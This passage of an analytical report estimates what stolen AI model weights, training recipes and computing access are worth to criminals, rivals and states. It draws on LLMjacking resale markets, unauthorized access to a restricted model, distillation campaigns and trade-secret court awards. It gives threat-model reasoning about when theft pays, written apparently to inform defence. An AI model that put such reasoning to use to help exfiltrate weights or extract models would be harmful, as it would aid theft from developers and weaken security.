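Weights reveal a model's architecture but, in Banerjee's view, not much else about how the developer made it. A thief might be able to extract secrets from a model trained on its developer's internal documents by asking it the right questions. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

Because a training recipe can serve several generations of models, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some recipes have more strategic value than any single model, at least to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use them.

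One way to put a price on a recipe is by the computing it saves. Suppose a buyer spends *T* a year on training, and the recipe makes training *k* times cheaper. The same money now buys models that would have cost *kT*, so the recipe saves

*kT − T = (k − 1)T*

a year. This assumes that the buyer would have wanted those better models at the old price. A buyer who only wants the same models for less money saves *T − T/k*, which is always a smaller amount. Most buyers will fall somewhere in between.

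Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A complete recipe that is a year ahead of the buyer's own methods might therefore have a *k* of 3. The table compares such a recipe with a single technique that makes training 1.2 times cheaper, both for a small firm and for a national champion (a large company backed by its government). The spending figures are illustrative.

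| Buyer and yearly training budget | One technique (*k* = 1.2) | A year's lead in methods (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, $10 million | $1.7 million to $2 million | $6.7 million to $20 million |
| National champion, $2 billion | $333 million to $400 million | $1.3 billion to $4 billion |

The champion gets 200 times as much from the same recipe because its budget is 200 times larger. In practice the gap would be smaller, since the champion's researchers will already have discovered more of the recipe. But even a 5% improvement in the champion's methods would save it $100 million a year, five times the most the small firm could save with a *k* of 3. A criminal group that doesn't train models has no training costs to cut, so it would do best to sell the recipe to the largest developer willing to deal with it.

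These figures assume that the recipe works for everything the buyer trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "transferability" for how easily a technique carries over to other kinds of model, hardware or task. A method that depends on Google's own chips may be of little use to a company that has only Nvidia chips. If the 1.2 technique applied to a quarter of the champion's training, the yearly saving would be at most $100 million instead of $400 million.

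A recipe is also valuable only until a better method replaces it or others discover it for themselves. At a threefold annual rate of progress, the industry cuts training costs by a factor of 1.2 about every two months. If the next advance made the stolen technique obsolete after two months, the champion would save about $67 million. If the technique kept working alongside newer methods and nobody else found it for 18 months, the saving would be $600 million. An outsider would struggle to predict which was more likely.

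The DeepSeek case shows how quickly a recipe can lose its value. If better methods explain the whole elevenfold gap between Meta's training run and DeepSeek's, having them earlier could have saved Meta about $56 million of its $62 million. The other formula gives $620 million, but only if Meta would have paid eleven times as much for a better model. Once DeepSeek published its technical report in December 2024, nobody had reason to pay a thief for whatever it explained.

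### Stolen computing access

An intruder who uses a developer's chips or models gains at most what it would have cost to rent the same access, provided the intruder could have rented it.

Stealing enough chip time to train a frontier model would be very hard to hide, because the run would occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Most known thefts of computing access involve using finished models at someone else's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". Okta, which makes login software, describes three victims: one organisation billed nearly $1 million, another that lost $600,000 in AI credits, and a software architect billed $25,000.

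Thieves earn less than their victims lose. Eilon Cohen and Ariel Fogel (2026), of the security company Pillar Security, set up a decoy AI server and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. They traced some of the attacks to silver.inc, the first marketplace of its kind to be publicly documented by name. It sold access at 40% to 60% below the official price, according to Techzine, and took payment through PayPal and cryptocurrency, according to Sysdig. At those discounts, stolen credits officially priced at $600,000 would bring in $240,000 to $360,000. The people who steal the logins may earn very little of this, as Rescana (2026) reports that stolen accounts sell for as little as $30 each.

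Prices are even lower in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes resellers, known as "transfer stations", that sell access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. Much of the discount comes from breaking Anthropic's terms rather than from outright theft. Resellers collect free trial credits, sell unused quota from other people's accounts, and split one $200 subscription among several customers. Some also use stolen credit cards, as did some of the resellers Matt Lenhard investigated (summarised in Willison, 2026). Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from recording customers' conversations and selling them as training data, though she couldn't confirm how common this is.

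The discounts partly reflect worse goods. By Qian's account, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that what resellers offered as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the official version. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap ones gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Those numbers are too small to rule out chance, and a difference doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model. Five resellers also reported thousands more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, which can raise the bill. An advertised 90% discount may therefore be much smaller once lower quality and extra tokens are counted.

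This makes it harder to profit from selling access to stolen weights. Customers willing to use a dubious seller already have many to choose from, and those sellers don't have to buy chips.

The rental price understates what access to a model is worth to a rival that wants to distil it. If the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly extracted from Claude had averaged 2,000 tokens of output, they would have cost about $1 million at $40 per million tokens. The research that MiniMax could skip by training on them might well be worth many times that.

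A model that isn't for rent has no price to use as a measure of what access is worth. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that a group of outsiders reached in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, reported on 21 April that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, which The Next Web dates to 7 April. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group still had access when Bloomberg's report came out.

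Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its core systems were affected. A week later, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, said that three people had reportedly been involved and that Anthropic had revoked their access.

The group apparently had no interest in the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict the model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that it used Mythos for harmless tasks. An ordinary model could probably have done these about as well, so the access was worth little more to the group than the fun of having it. A state might have spent the same two weeks looking for software flaws. If it had found five worth $500,000 each, the access would have been worth $2.5 million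 to a buyer who would otherwise have paid for them, though a sudden supply of flaws would push their price down.

### Value by asset and buyer

| Asset | Criminal group | Rival firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An extortion payment or a sale to a state; private use adds little to what open-weight models offer | At most the cost of building the model; hard to sell openly, but useful for internal research | Potentially the highest value, for secret intelligence and military use, and above all for speeding up AI research with an unreleased model |
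| Training recipe | Only what a developer would pay for it | Between *T − T/k* and *(k − 1)T* a year until the recipe goes out of date | The same saving on a national champion's larger budget; little without chips and engineers |
| Computing access | Resale at roughly 10% to 60% of the official price | The rent it avoids, plus training data for distillation | Little for models it can rent; possibly millions of dollars for a restricted one, until the developer cuts it off |

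## How fast a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while its substitutes keep improving. The thief gains only from the stolen model's advantage over those substitutes, and only while that advantage lasts. In the formula *V = min(K, B − S)*, *S* rises whenever somebody releases a better open-weight model. A firm that could earn $10 million a month more with a stolen model than with the best substitute would gain $120 million if its advantage lasted a year, but $20 million if it lasted two months.

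Estimating *V* therefore requires the model's lead time, the number of months it is ahead of the best available substitute. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and most of their estimates fall between four and ten months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, it found that the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 matched the best model of any kind from four months earlier, on average.

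The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It generously counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

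The same data can also give a figure of seven months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability alone. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated computer networks. One network required a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the short tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six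 to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matches Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months. In overall ability, the assessment found that it matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

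Later and narrower measurements fall in the same range. In October 2026, Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in hacking and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The leading open-weight model in the hacking comparison was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. A study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder summarises, put the lag in offensive hacking at about 5.7 months.

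### Why the estimates differ

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so a model may do better on those than on private ones its developer has never seen. An informal comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long it took an open-weight model to match a score after a closed model first reached it. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Epoch thinks its own four-month figure may be too low because of such tuning.

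For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI wrote itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. But two months later, GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind on Epoch's broader index.

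A thief wants a model for real work, which probably resembles the private tests more than the public ones. The thief's lead may therefore be closer to eight to ten months.

The lag also varies widely by subject. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 98.6% of the questions on a mathematics competition correctly, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview answered 99.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. A thief would gain a lot by stealing Mythos Preview for hacking, but almost nothing by stealing it for competition mathematics, which a free model already does about as well.

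All these measurements show the age of the closed models that open-weight models can match today, but a thief needs to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. The two periods are equal only if open-weight developers keep up their pace. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether those developers will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

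The measurements also leave out models that nobody outside the developer can test. Epoch notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, which is another reason its figure may be too low. A thief who copies a model before its release gets a longer lead over open-weight models. If the developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and open-weight models catch up four months after the release, a thief who copies it on completion has a seven-month lead.

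### The months a thief can use

Part of the lead is gone before the thief can use the model:

*useful months = lead time − months needed to steal and set up the model*

Both periods start when the lead starts, which for an unreleased model is the day the developer finishes it. Setup includes finding chips and getting the model to run on them.

| Lead time | One-month delay | Two-month delay | Four-month delay |
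|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 months | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 months | 9 | 8 | 6 |

With a two-month delay before the thief can use the model, a four-month lead leaves two useful months and a seven-month lead leaves five. Stealing a model three months before its release therefore makes it far more valuable to the thief, because a lead that is 75% longer gives two and a half times as much use.

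The difference is larger still if the advantage shrinks gradually. Suppose a stolen model starts out worth *a* dollars a month more than its substitute, and that this advantage falls steadily to zero over a lead of *L* months. A thief who needs *d* months to get going collects

*a(L − d)² ÷ 2L*

If the advantage starts at $10 million a month and shrinks steadily, a stolen model is worth $5 million with a four-month lead and $18 million with a seven-month lead, assuming a two-month delay. If the advantage stayed at $10 million a month until the lead ended, the model would be worth $20 million and $50 million for the same two leads. Open-weight models improve in jumps, so the true value probably lies between these estimates.

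On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a capable state (OC4) lasts a year. If it began the day a model came out with a four-month lead, it would deliver the weights eight months after they had stopped being worth stealing. A state that expects to need a year has to begin before the model exists, so its target is the developer rather than any one model.

Because a stolen model loses its value quickly, lasting access is worth more to an attacker than a single file. Suppose that a developer finishes a new best model every two months, that each stays ahead of open-weight models for four months, and that an intruder needs two months to copy each one and get it running. The intruder's newest working copy is then always between two and four months old, so it is always ahead of the open-weight alternatives. In the first year the intruder gets ten useful months, compared with two from a single theft.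 A developer that shuts the intruder out after the first copy prevents four-fifths of that gain, even though it can't get the stolen file back. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only one chance, and an attacker who expects to be shut out quickly should value the operation at two useful months rather than ten.

### The same ability at a lower price

A stolen model can also become uneconomic before anything surpasses it, because substitutes get cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models by their cost per task, on tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

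Those drops, of 60% and 98%, are too different to support a yearly rate. The first implies that prices fall about fifteenfold a year, and the second implies an implausible nine-thousandfold. Both comparisons move from an expensive American company to a cheap Chinese one, so they reflect differences in profit margins and strategy as well as technical progress. They also cover only tasks easy enough for both models to solve reliably. In an equally extreme earlier comparison, Epoch found in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, released the month before, at a thirtieth of the cost.

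A thief doesn't pay the developer's profit margin, which is roughly 45% of the price judging by Anthropic's accounts. Without that margin, each of AISI's tasks would cost roughly $8 to run on a stolen copy of Opus 4.6, still more than the same task costs on GLM-5.2 at full price. By June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6's release, a stolen copy would therefore have been poor value for these tasks, though still somewhat useful for the software work on which CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker. Running costs matter even more if Ord is right that models will use much more computing per answer.

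Buyers with modest needs have even cheaper options. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, about a ninth of the current price of the strongest closed models. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. A criminal group with a single gaming computer could therefore run a model as good as last year's best without stealing anything.

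Some of the uses that make weights attractive to states are getting cheaper too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Attacks like these stop working once users install the update, so they are worth much less than flaws that nobody else knows about. But a state that wanted such attacks in October did not need to steal a model.

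### Distillation as a rival to theft

An attacker who wants something better than the best open-weight model can distil a closed one by training another model on its outputs. The policy researcher Helen Toner told a Senate committee that major AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash (Toner, 2026). The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

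The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, that distillation was the core of the six accused companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said it significantly shortened development and lowered the cost of training a frontier model. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also use.

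*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a single distillation campaign, though its publisher, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the matter. It describes MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, much less time than a thief would need to steal the new model's weights.

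The campaign was probably cheap. If each exchange averaged 3,000 output tokens, 13 million exchanges would produce 39 billion tokens, which would cost about $0.6 million at $15 per million tokens. This estimate excludes the text that MiniMax sent to Claude, which can be long in coding work. Even if that text made the bill five times larger, the total of about $3 million would be about 2% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

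Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. These would cost about $1.3 million on the same assumptions as the $0.6 million estimate. That is slightly more than RAND's upper limit for spending on an OC3 operation by a criminal syndicate, but distillation almost always yields usable data, whereas a theft may well fail.

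The three agencies also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it excludes the true cost of the distilled data. The price of the data itself would hardly change the figure. Anthropic counted just over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, which would cost about $7,000 at the same rates. The agencies have a stronger point if they mean the research that DeepSeek avoided by using other companies' outputs. But the models they list as distilled include Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which came out after DeepSeek-V3's first release in December 2024. Data from those two could have helped only with later versions, which the $5.6 million doesn't cover.

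Distillation lowers the value of a theft by raising *S*. For the company that would earn $300 million with a stolen model and $200 million with an open-weight one, the theft is worth $100 million. If distillation would let it earn $270 million and would cost $10 million in tokens and training, its best alternative would be worth $260 million and the theft only $40 million. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune about the Alibaba case, describes distillation as a cheaper way to close the gap than stealing servers or smuggling chips.

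For some buyers, distillation is a weaker substitute for stolen weights. A distiller needs chips to train the imitation, and Anthropic argues that extraction on this scale requires advanced ones. A state with enough chips to run a model but not to train one would still want the weights. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, so distillation does little to reduce the value of an unreleased model.

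DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.AI make many of the strongest open-weight models. If distillation is as important to them as the agencies say, it helps keep closed models' leads short. Blocking it would protect a developer's sales, but would also lengthen those leads and make the closed models' weights more worth stealing. A developer that improves its defences against distillation should therefore expect to need better protection for its weights.

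### When the value might not fall

The case for rapid decline depends on open-weight models staying close behind, and the evidence on that is mixed. Epoch put the average lag at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and at four months in early 2026. The comparison of 17 benchmarks also shows the gap growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability is shrinking. These changes are small compared with the disagreement between methods, so they aren't good evidence of a trend.

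Open-weight releases could also slow or stop. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 while it completed safety work. At first, it gave access only to selected security partners. By mid-October Epoch was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model, so the delay seems to have lasted no more than about two months. But a two-month delay would extend a four-month lead to six months, and a thief who needs two months to get started would then have four months of useful time instead of two.

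If the strongest developers stopped publishing weights, a stolen model could keep its advantage over anything a buyer could download. Its value to an ordinary firm would still fall, since the firm could rent newer closed models. It could stay valuable for years to a government that can't rent those models or doesn't want an American company reading its questions.

The strongest reason to doubt this decline is that some stolen models could speed up AI research. If a stolen model made a country's research 1.7 times faster and open-weight models caught up with it after two months, the country would keep about a month and a half of extra progress. If they took five months, it would keep about three and a half. Its competitors could then use the open-weight models to speed up their own research, so its lead would stop growing unless it had already used its head start to build a better model. If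 it had, each new model could help it build the next one sooner, and the value of the theft would keep rising after the stolen model was obsolete.

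## What courts and settlements say technology secrets are worth

The estimates of *V* so far depend on assumptions about what a thief could earn. American courts have put figures on actual thefts, and they can order a company to hand over its accounts and internal emails, so their judgments are some of the best evidence of what stolen technology brings in. But a court decides how much the taker should pay the owner, which can be very different from what the secret was worth to the taker.

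### The three measures

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Unreleased weights and training recipes should normally qualify. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (text on govinfo) lets the owner recover its own loss, plus any gain to the taker not already counted in that loss. A court can instead award a reasonable royalty, roughly the licence fee the two companies would have agreed on. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add punitive damages of up to twice the compensation.

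The taker's gain can mean either the profit it made with the secret or the research and development cost it avoided. In the formula *V = min(K, B − S)*, the profit corresponds to *B* and the avoided cost to *K*, so the taker's gain is the measure closest to what an attacker would pay. Both versions tend to be too high because neither subtracts *S*, what the taker could have earned without the theft. A royalty should be below *V*, because no company would willingly pay more for a licence than it expects to gain from it. The owner's loss may be larger or smaller than *V* and is a poor guide to it.

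### What Hytera gained from Motorola's radios

*Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Hamilton, 2024), an opinion of the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, gives an unusually full set of figures for a single theft. Motorola and the Chinese company Hytera are the two main competitors in the world market for two-way radio systems. After failing for years to develop its own high-end digital radios, Hytera hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, giving the first of them shares later worth about $2.5 million. The engineers brought thousands of Motorola's technical documents with them, including source code. Between 2010 and 2014, Hytera launched radios that worked just like Motorola's, which it sold to governments and emergency services around the world.

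The trial judge found that Hytera made $136.3 million in profit from these radios between 2010 and May 2016, and another $135.8 million by June 2019. He also found that Hytera had avoided $73.6 million in research costs, and that Motorola had lost $86.2 million in profits since May 2016.

In 2020 the jury awarded Motorola the full $764.6 million it asked for, including $418.8 million in punitive damages. The award counted $73.6 million twice, because the jury added the research costs Hytera had avoided to Hytera's profits, which were already higher because it hadn't paid for that research. The judge removed the $73.6 million and cut the punitive damages to match, which brought the total down to $543.7 million.

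The Seventh Circuit then reduced the total again. The $136.3 million for the earlier period came under copyright law, which didn't let Motorola recover profits from Hytera's foreign sales. Hamilton expected this part to shrink by perhaps a factor of ten. The reduction had nothing to do with the technology's value, since Hytera had still earned the money. The court upheld $407.4 million under the trade-secrets statute, two-thirds of it punitive.

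Hytera made $272 million in profit over about nine and a half years, and developing the radios itself would have cost $73.6 million, so with hindsight the theft was worth at most $73.6 million to Hytera by the formula. That is probably too low, because Hytera had already worked on the project for three years without producing a prototype, according to a later order in the same case, the Northern District of Illinois' *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2025). Its profits later averaged about $29 million a year, so another two years of delay would raise *K* to about $131 million. If Hytera would never have succeeded, the theft was worth up to the full $272 million, less whatever it could have made by selling more of its cheaper, non-infringing radios.

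Nobody has settled how much of the profit came from Hytera's own work. Judge Hamilton held that the trial judge had wrongly excluded that argument, but he let the award stand because another permitted calculation, Motorola's lost profits plus Hytera's avoided cost, gave a larger sum of $159.8 million. That sum may be fair compensation, but it doesn't measure either company's gain because it adds one's loss to the other's saving.

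For sales after June 2019, the judge set a royalty of $80.32 per radio and $378.16 per repeater, a device that relays radio signals. Hamilton describes this royalty as 100% of Hytera's profits on the products. No company would agree to pay that much, so the royalty is another estimate of the taker's profit rather than of a negotiated price, which a royalty in principle approximates.

In 2025 the district court found that Hytera's redesigned radios, launched in 2021, were still based on Motorola's work. It ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in missed royalties and $11.2 million in interest. Hytera was therefore still earning money from the stolen technology more than thirteen years after the engineers took it. Model weights can lose most of their value in months, so awards based on many years of sales are a poor guide to what weights are worth.

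### The dispute over avoided cost

AI developers spend so much on research that avoided cost would usually be their largest damages claim. Courts disagree about when an owner can recover it.

The main case concerns Facets, a program that American health insurers use to process claims. Its maker, TriZetto, used Syntel as a subcontractor and gave it access to confidential code, tools and manuals. After the two fell out, Syntel used the material to sell its own services to TriZetto's customers. The figures in the Second Circuit's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. the TriZetto Grp* (2023) and a later verdict give very different values for what Syntel took.

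| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Syntel's profit from one large job | $0.8 million |
| TriZetto's lost profit on the same job | $8.5 million |
| TriZetto's lost profits, including price cuts (retrial) | Nearly $70 million |
| Reasonable royalty, set at half the avoided cost | $142 million |
| Avoided development cost | $285 million |
| All of TriZetto's spending on developing Facets | Over $500 million |
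| What Syntel hoped to make with the secrets | $1 billion |

The first jury based its award on avoided cost and gave $285 million, nearly 350 times Syntel's profit. It also awarded twice as much in punitive damages, which the trial judge later halved.

In 2023 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the $285 million award. It held that avoided-cost damages had to compensate for harm beyond the $8.5 million in lost profits, and it found no such harm. TriZetto still had its secrets and was making money from them. An injunction had stopped Syntel from using them, so Syntel could no longer profit from any savings. The court accepted that avoided-cost damages might be appropriate in other cases, such as when the taker builds a competing product, when the theft destroys the secret's value to its owner, or when a court can't stop further use.

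The Seventh Circuit had been more generous in 2020. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, had used secrets from the software maker Epic to compare Epic's health-records program with its own. Tata's attempt to enter the American market failed and Epic suffered no economic harm, but the court upheld $140 million in avoided cost because the secrets had given Tata a head start. The Second Circuit criticised this reasoning in a passage that TriZetto (2023) reproduced in its petition to the Supreme Court.

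Hamilton's opinion in the Motorola case brought the two courts closer. He agreed with the Second Circuit's rule and found that Hytera's theft met it because the company had used the secrets to develop its own product. Law360's *7th Circ. Ruling Muddies Split on Trade Secret Damages* (2024) discusses how the opinion complicated the split between the courts. The result may still depend on where the owner sues, according to Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*, which lists the Fifth and Seventh Circuits as still allowing avoided-cost damages.

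Lawyers also disagree about what the rule should be. IPWatchdog (2023) objects to requiring further harm because the statute, on a plain reading, lets owners recover their loss "and" the taker's additional gain. Yoo (2026) defends the Second Circuit in principle, arguing that this remedy should compensate owners without overcompensating them.

That argument is about who should end up with the money, but an analyst estimating *V* needs to know whether the taker would have spent it. Syntel almost certainly wouldn't have spent $285 million to recreate Facets, because it sold services rather than software, and TriZetto routinely let other service companies use the same material, often for free. Syntel therefore had a cheap, legal alternative, and the theft was worth much less to it than Facets had cost to develop.

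Syntel's hopes also matter because an attacker decides how much to spend before knowing the outcome. Syntel hoped to make $1 billion. If that was revenue, and it earned the same 3% margin as on the job in the table, its expected profit was about $30 million. That is far more than it made before the injunction, but only about a tenth of the avoided cost.

At the retrial, TriZetto claimed that competition from Syntel had forced it to lower its prices. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* (2026) explains that Syntel had marketed itself as a cheaper alternative while using TriZetto's secrets. TriZetto's experts estimated its losses by comparing its prices with general inflation, and the court accepted that the price cuts had spread to customers Syntel never served. The money TriZetto lost on those customers stayed with them and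 didn't go to Syntel. An owner's loss can therefore be many times the taker's gain, even when both are measured correctly.

### A $2 billion verdict

In 2022 a Virginia jury ordered Pegasystems (Pega) to pay its competitor Appian $2.04 billion. Both companies sell software for automating complicated business processes with little programming. According to the Supreme Court of Virginia's opinion in *Appian Corporation v. Pegasystems* (Russell, 2026), Pega hired a developer who worked for a government contractor, one of Appian's customers. From 2012 to 2014 the developer, whom Pega's employees called their "spy", made videos of Appian's software for Pega and passed on confidential documents.

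One of Appian's experts traced five improvements in Pega's product to this information, including easier editing and a better mobile version. Another expert identified seven weaknesses in Appian's software as trade secrets, and Appian argued that Pega had used them in its marketing.

The jury based the award on Pega's profits. The trial judge told the jurors that Appian had to prove only Pega's sales, and that Pega then had to prove which of those sales had nothing to do with the secrets. But he stopped Pega from presenting evidence on that point. Pega's chief executive would have testified that more than half of the company's revenue came from customers for other products, which didn't compete with Appian's. Appian pointed to testimony from Pega's finance chief that the platform brought in at least 90% of revenue.

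In January 2026 the Supreme Court of Virginia agreed that there was enough evidence to find that Pega had taken trade secrets. But it also found serious errors in how the trial court had handled damages and other evidence, and upheld an order for a new trial, so the $2.04 billion award no longer stands.

The award would have been a bad estimate of *V* even if the trial had been fair. If half of Pega's revenue came from unrelated products, and those were as profitable as the rest, the figure would drop to about $1 billion. Pega had been in the business for nearly two decades before Appian and would have kept selling its existing product without the spying, so *S* was probably most of its profit. If the secrets had raised Pega's profits by 5%, for example, they would account for only about $100 million of the $2.04 billion.

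Another check is to divide the award by the number of times the companies competed for a customer, which was more than 200 between 2013 and 2021. That comes to about $10 million per contest, including those that Pega lost or would have won anyway. The improvements may have helped with other sales too. The jury ordered the developer who supplied the information to pay $5,000.

Many people could also see Appian's software legitimately. Pega wanted to tell the jury about nearly 45,000 registrations for Appian's online forum and almost 14,000 for free trials. The trial judge had told the jury to ignore such numbers, and the Supreme Court of Virginia held that this was an error. The numbers also matter for valuation, because information that thousands of people can get is usually cheaper to obtain without a spy, which raises *S*.

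### Why awards differ from values

| Case | Secret | First verdict | Later result | Measure of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola v. Hytera | Source code and designs for digital radios | $764.6 million | $407.4 million upheld, plus a reduced copyright award | Taker's profits |
| Syntel v. TriZetto | Code, tools and manuals for health-insurance software | $855 million | About $222 million, including legal fees | Avoided cost, then owner's lost profits |
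| Appian v. Pegasystems | Features and weaknesses of a business software platform | $2.04 billion | Overturned, with a new trial ordered | Taker's profits |

Averaging the verdicts reported in headlines would give much too high a figure. The three juries awarded about $3.7 billion in total, and later rulings left roughly $630 million, not counting any new copyright award to Motorola or new verdict for Appian. Courts have thrown out smaller awards too. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial over a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. Another refused to restore $59.4 million for Insulet, a maker of insulin products, as Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. Won't Revive Insulet's $59M Trade Secrets Win* reports. Some large awards survive. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's challenge to a $168 million judgment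 for Computer Sciences Corporation, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge To $168M Trade Secret Award*.

Even the awards that survive are mostly punitive. After the retrial in the Syntel case, the judge left TriZetto with $70 million in compensation, about $140 million in punitive damages and more than $12 million in legal fees, as Law360's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius Limited v. The Trizetto Group, Inc* reports. Punitive damages belong in *R*, the risk cost, because they make a theft less attractive without changing what the secret is worth. A company that would have to pay three times its gain if it lost in court still profits on average if the chance of having to pay is below one in three.

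Settlements are harder to interpret. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, settled its suit against Uber for equity in 2018, and the battery makers LG Energy Solution and SK Innovation settled theirs in 2021. A settlement mainly reflects what each side expects from a trial. Suppose an owner has a 40% chance of winning $500 million, and each side would spend $20 million on the trial. The owner should accept anything above $180 million, and the taker should pay anything up to $220 million. That range is the same whether the secret was worth $50 million or $1 billion to the taker, provided the court would award $500 million in both cases. A payment in shares is even harder to value because it depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

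Prosecutors who want a large fine have a reason to choose the measure that gives a secret the highest value. The maximum fine for an organisation that commits economic espionage is the greatest of $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss from the crime (Congressional Research Service, 2024). For a secret with estimates as far apart as TriZetto's, three times the value could be $2.5 million or $855 million.

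The cases that reach court are also an unusual sample. Appian learned about the spying only in 2020, after the Pega manager who had arranged it lost his job, joined Appian, and told its lawyers. Motorola sued nine years after its engineers began downloading files for Hytera. A thief who uses a secret quietly may never appear in court records, and an intelligence service has no sales for a court to examine.

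Nearly all of those who took the secrets in these cases were direct competitors with their own products and customers. Hytera could put Motorola's code into radios it already knew how to manufacture and sell. A criminal group could have used the same files only by selling them to a company like Hytera. The awards are therefore better evidence of what a rival AI developer might gain from a theft than of what a criminal group or a government might.

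### A claim over stolen weights

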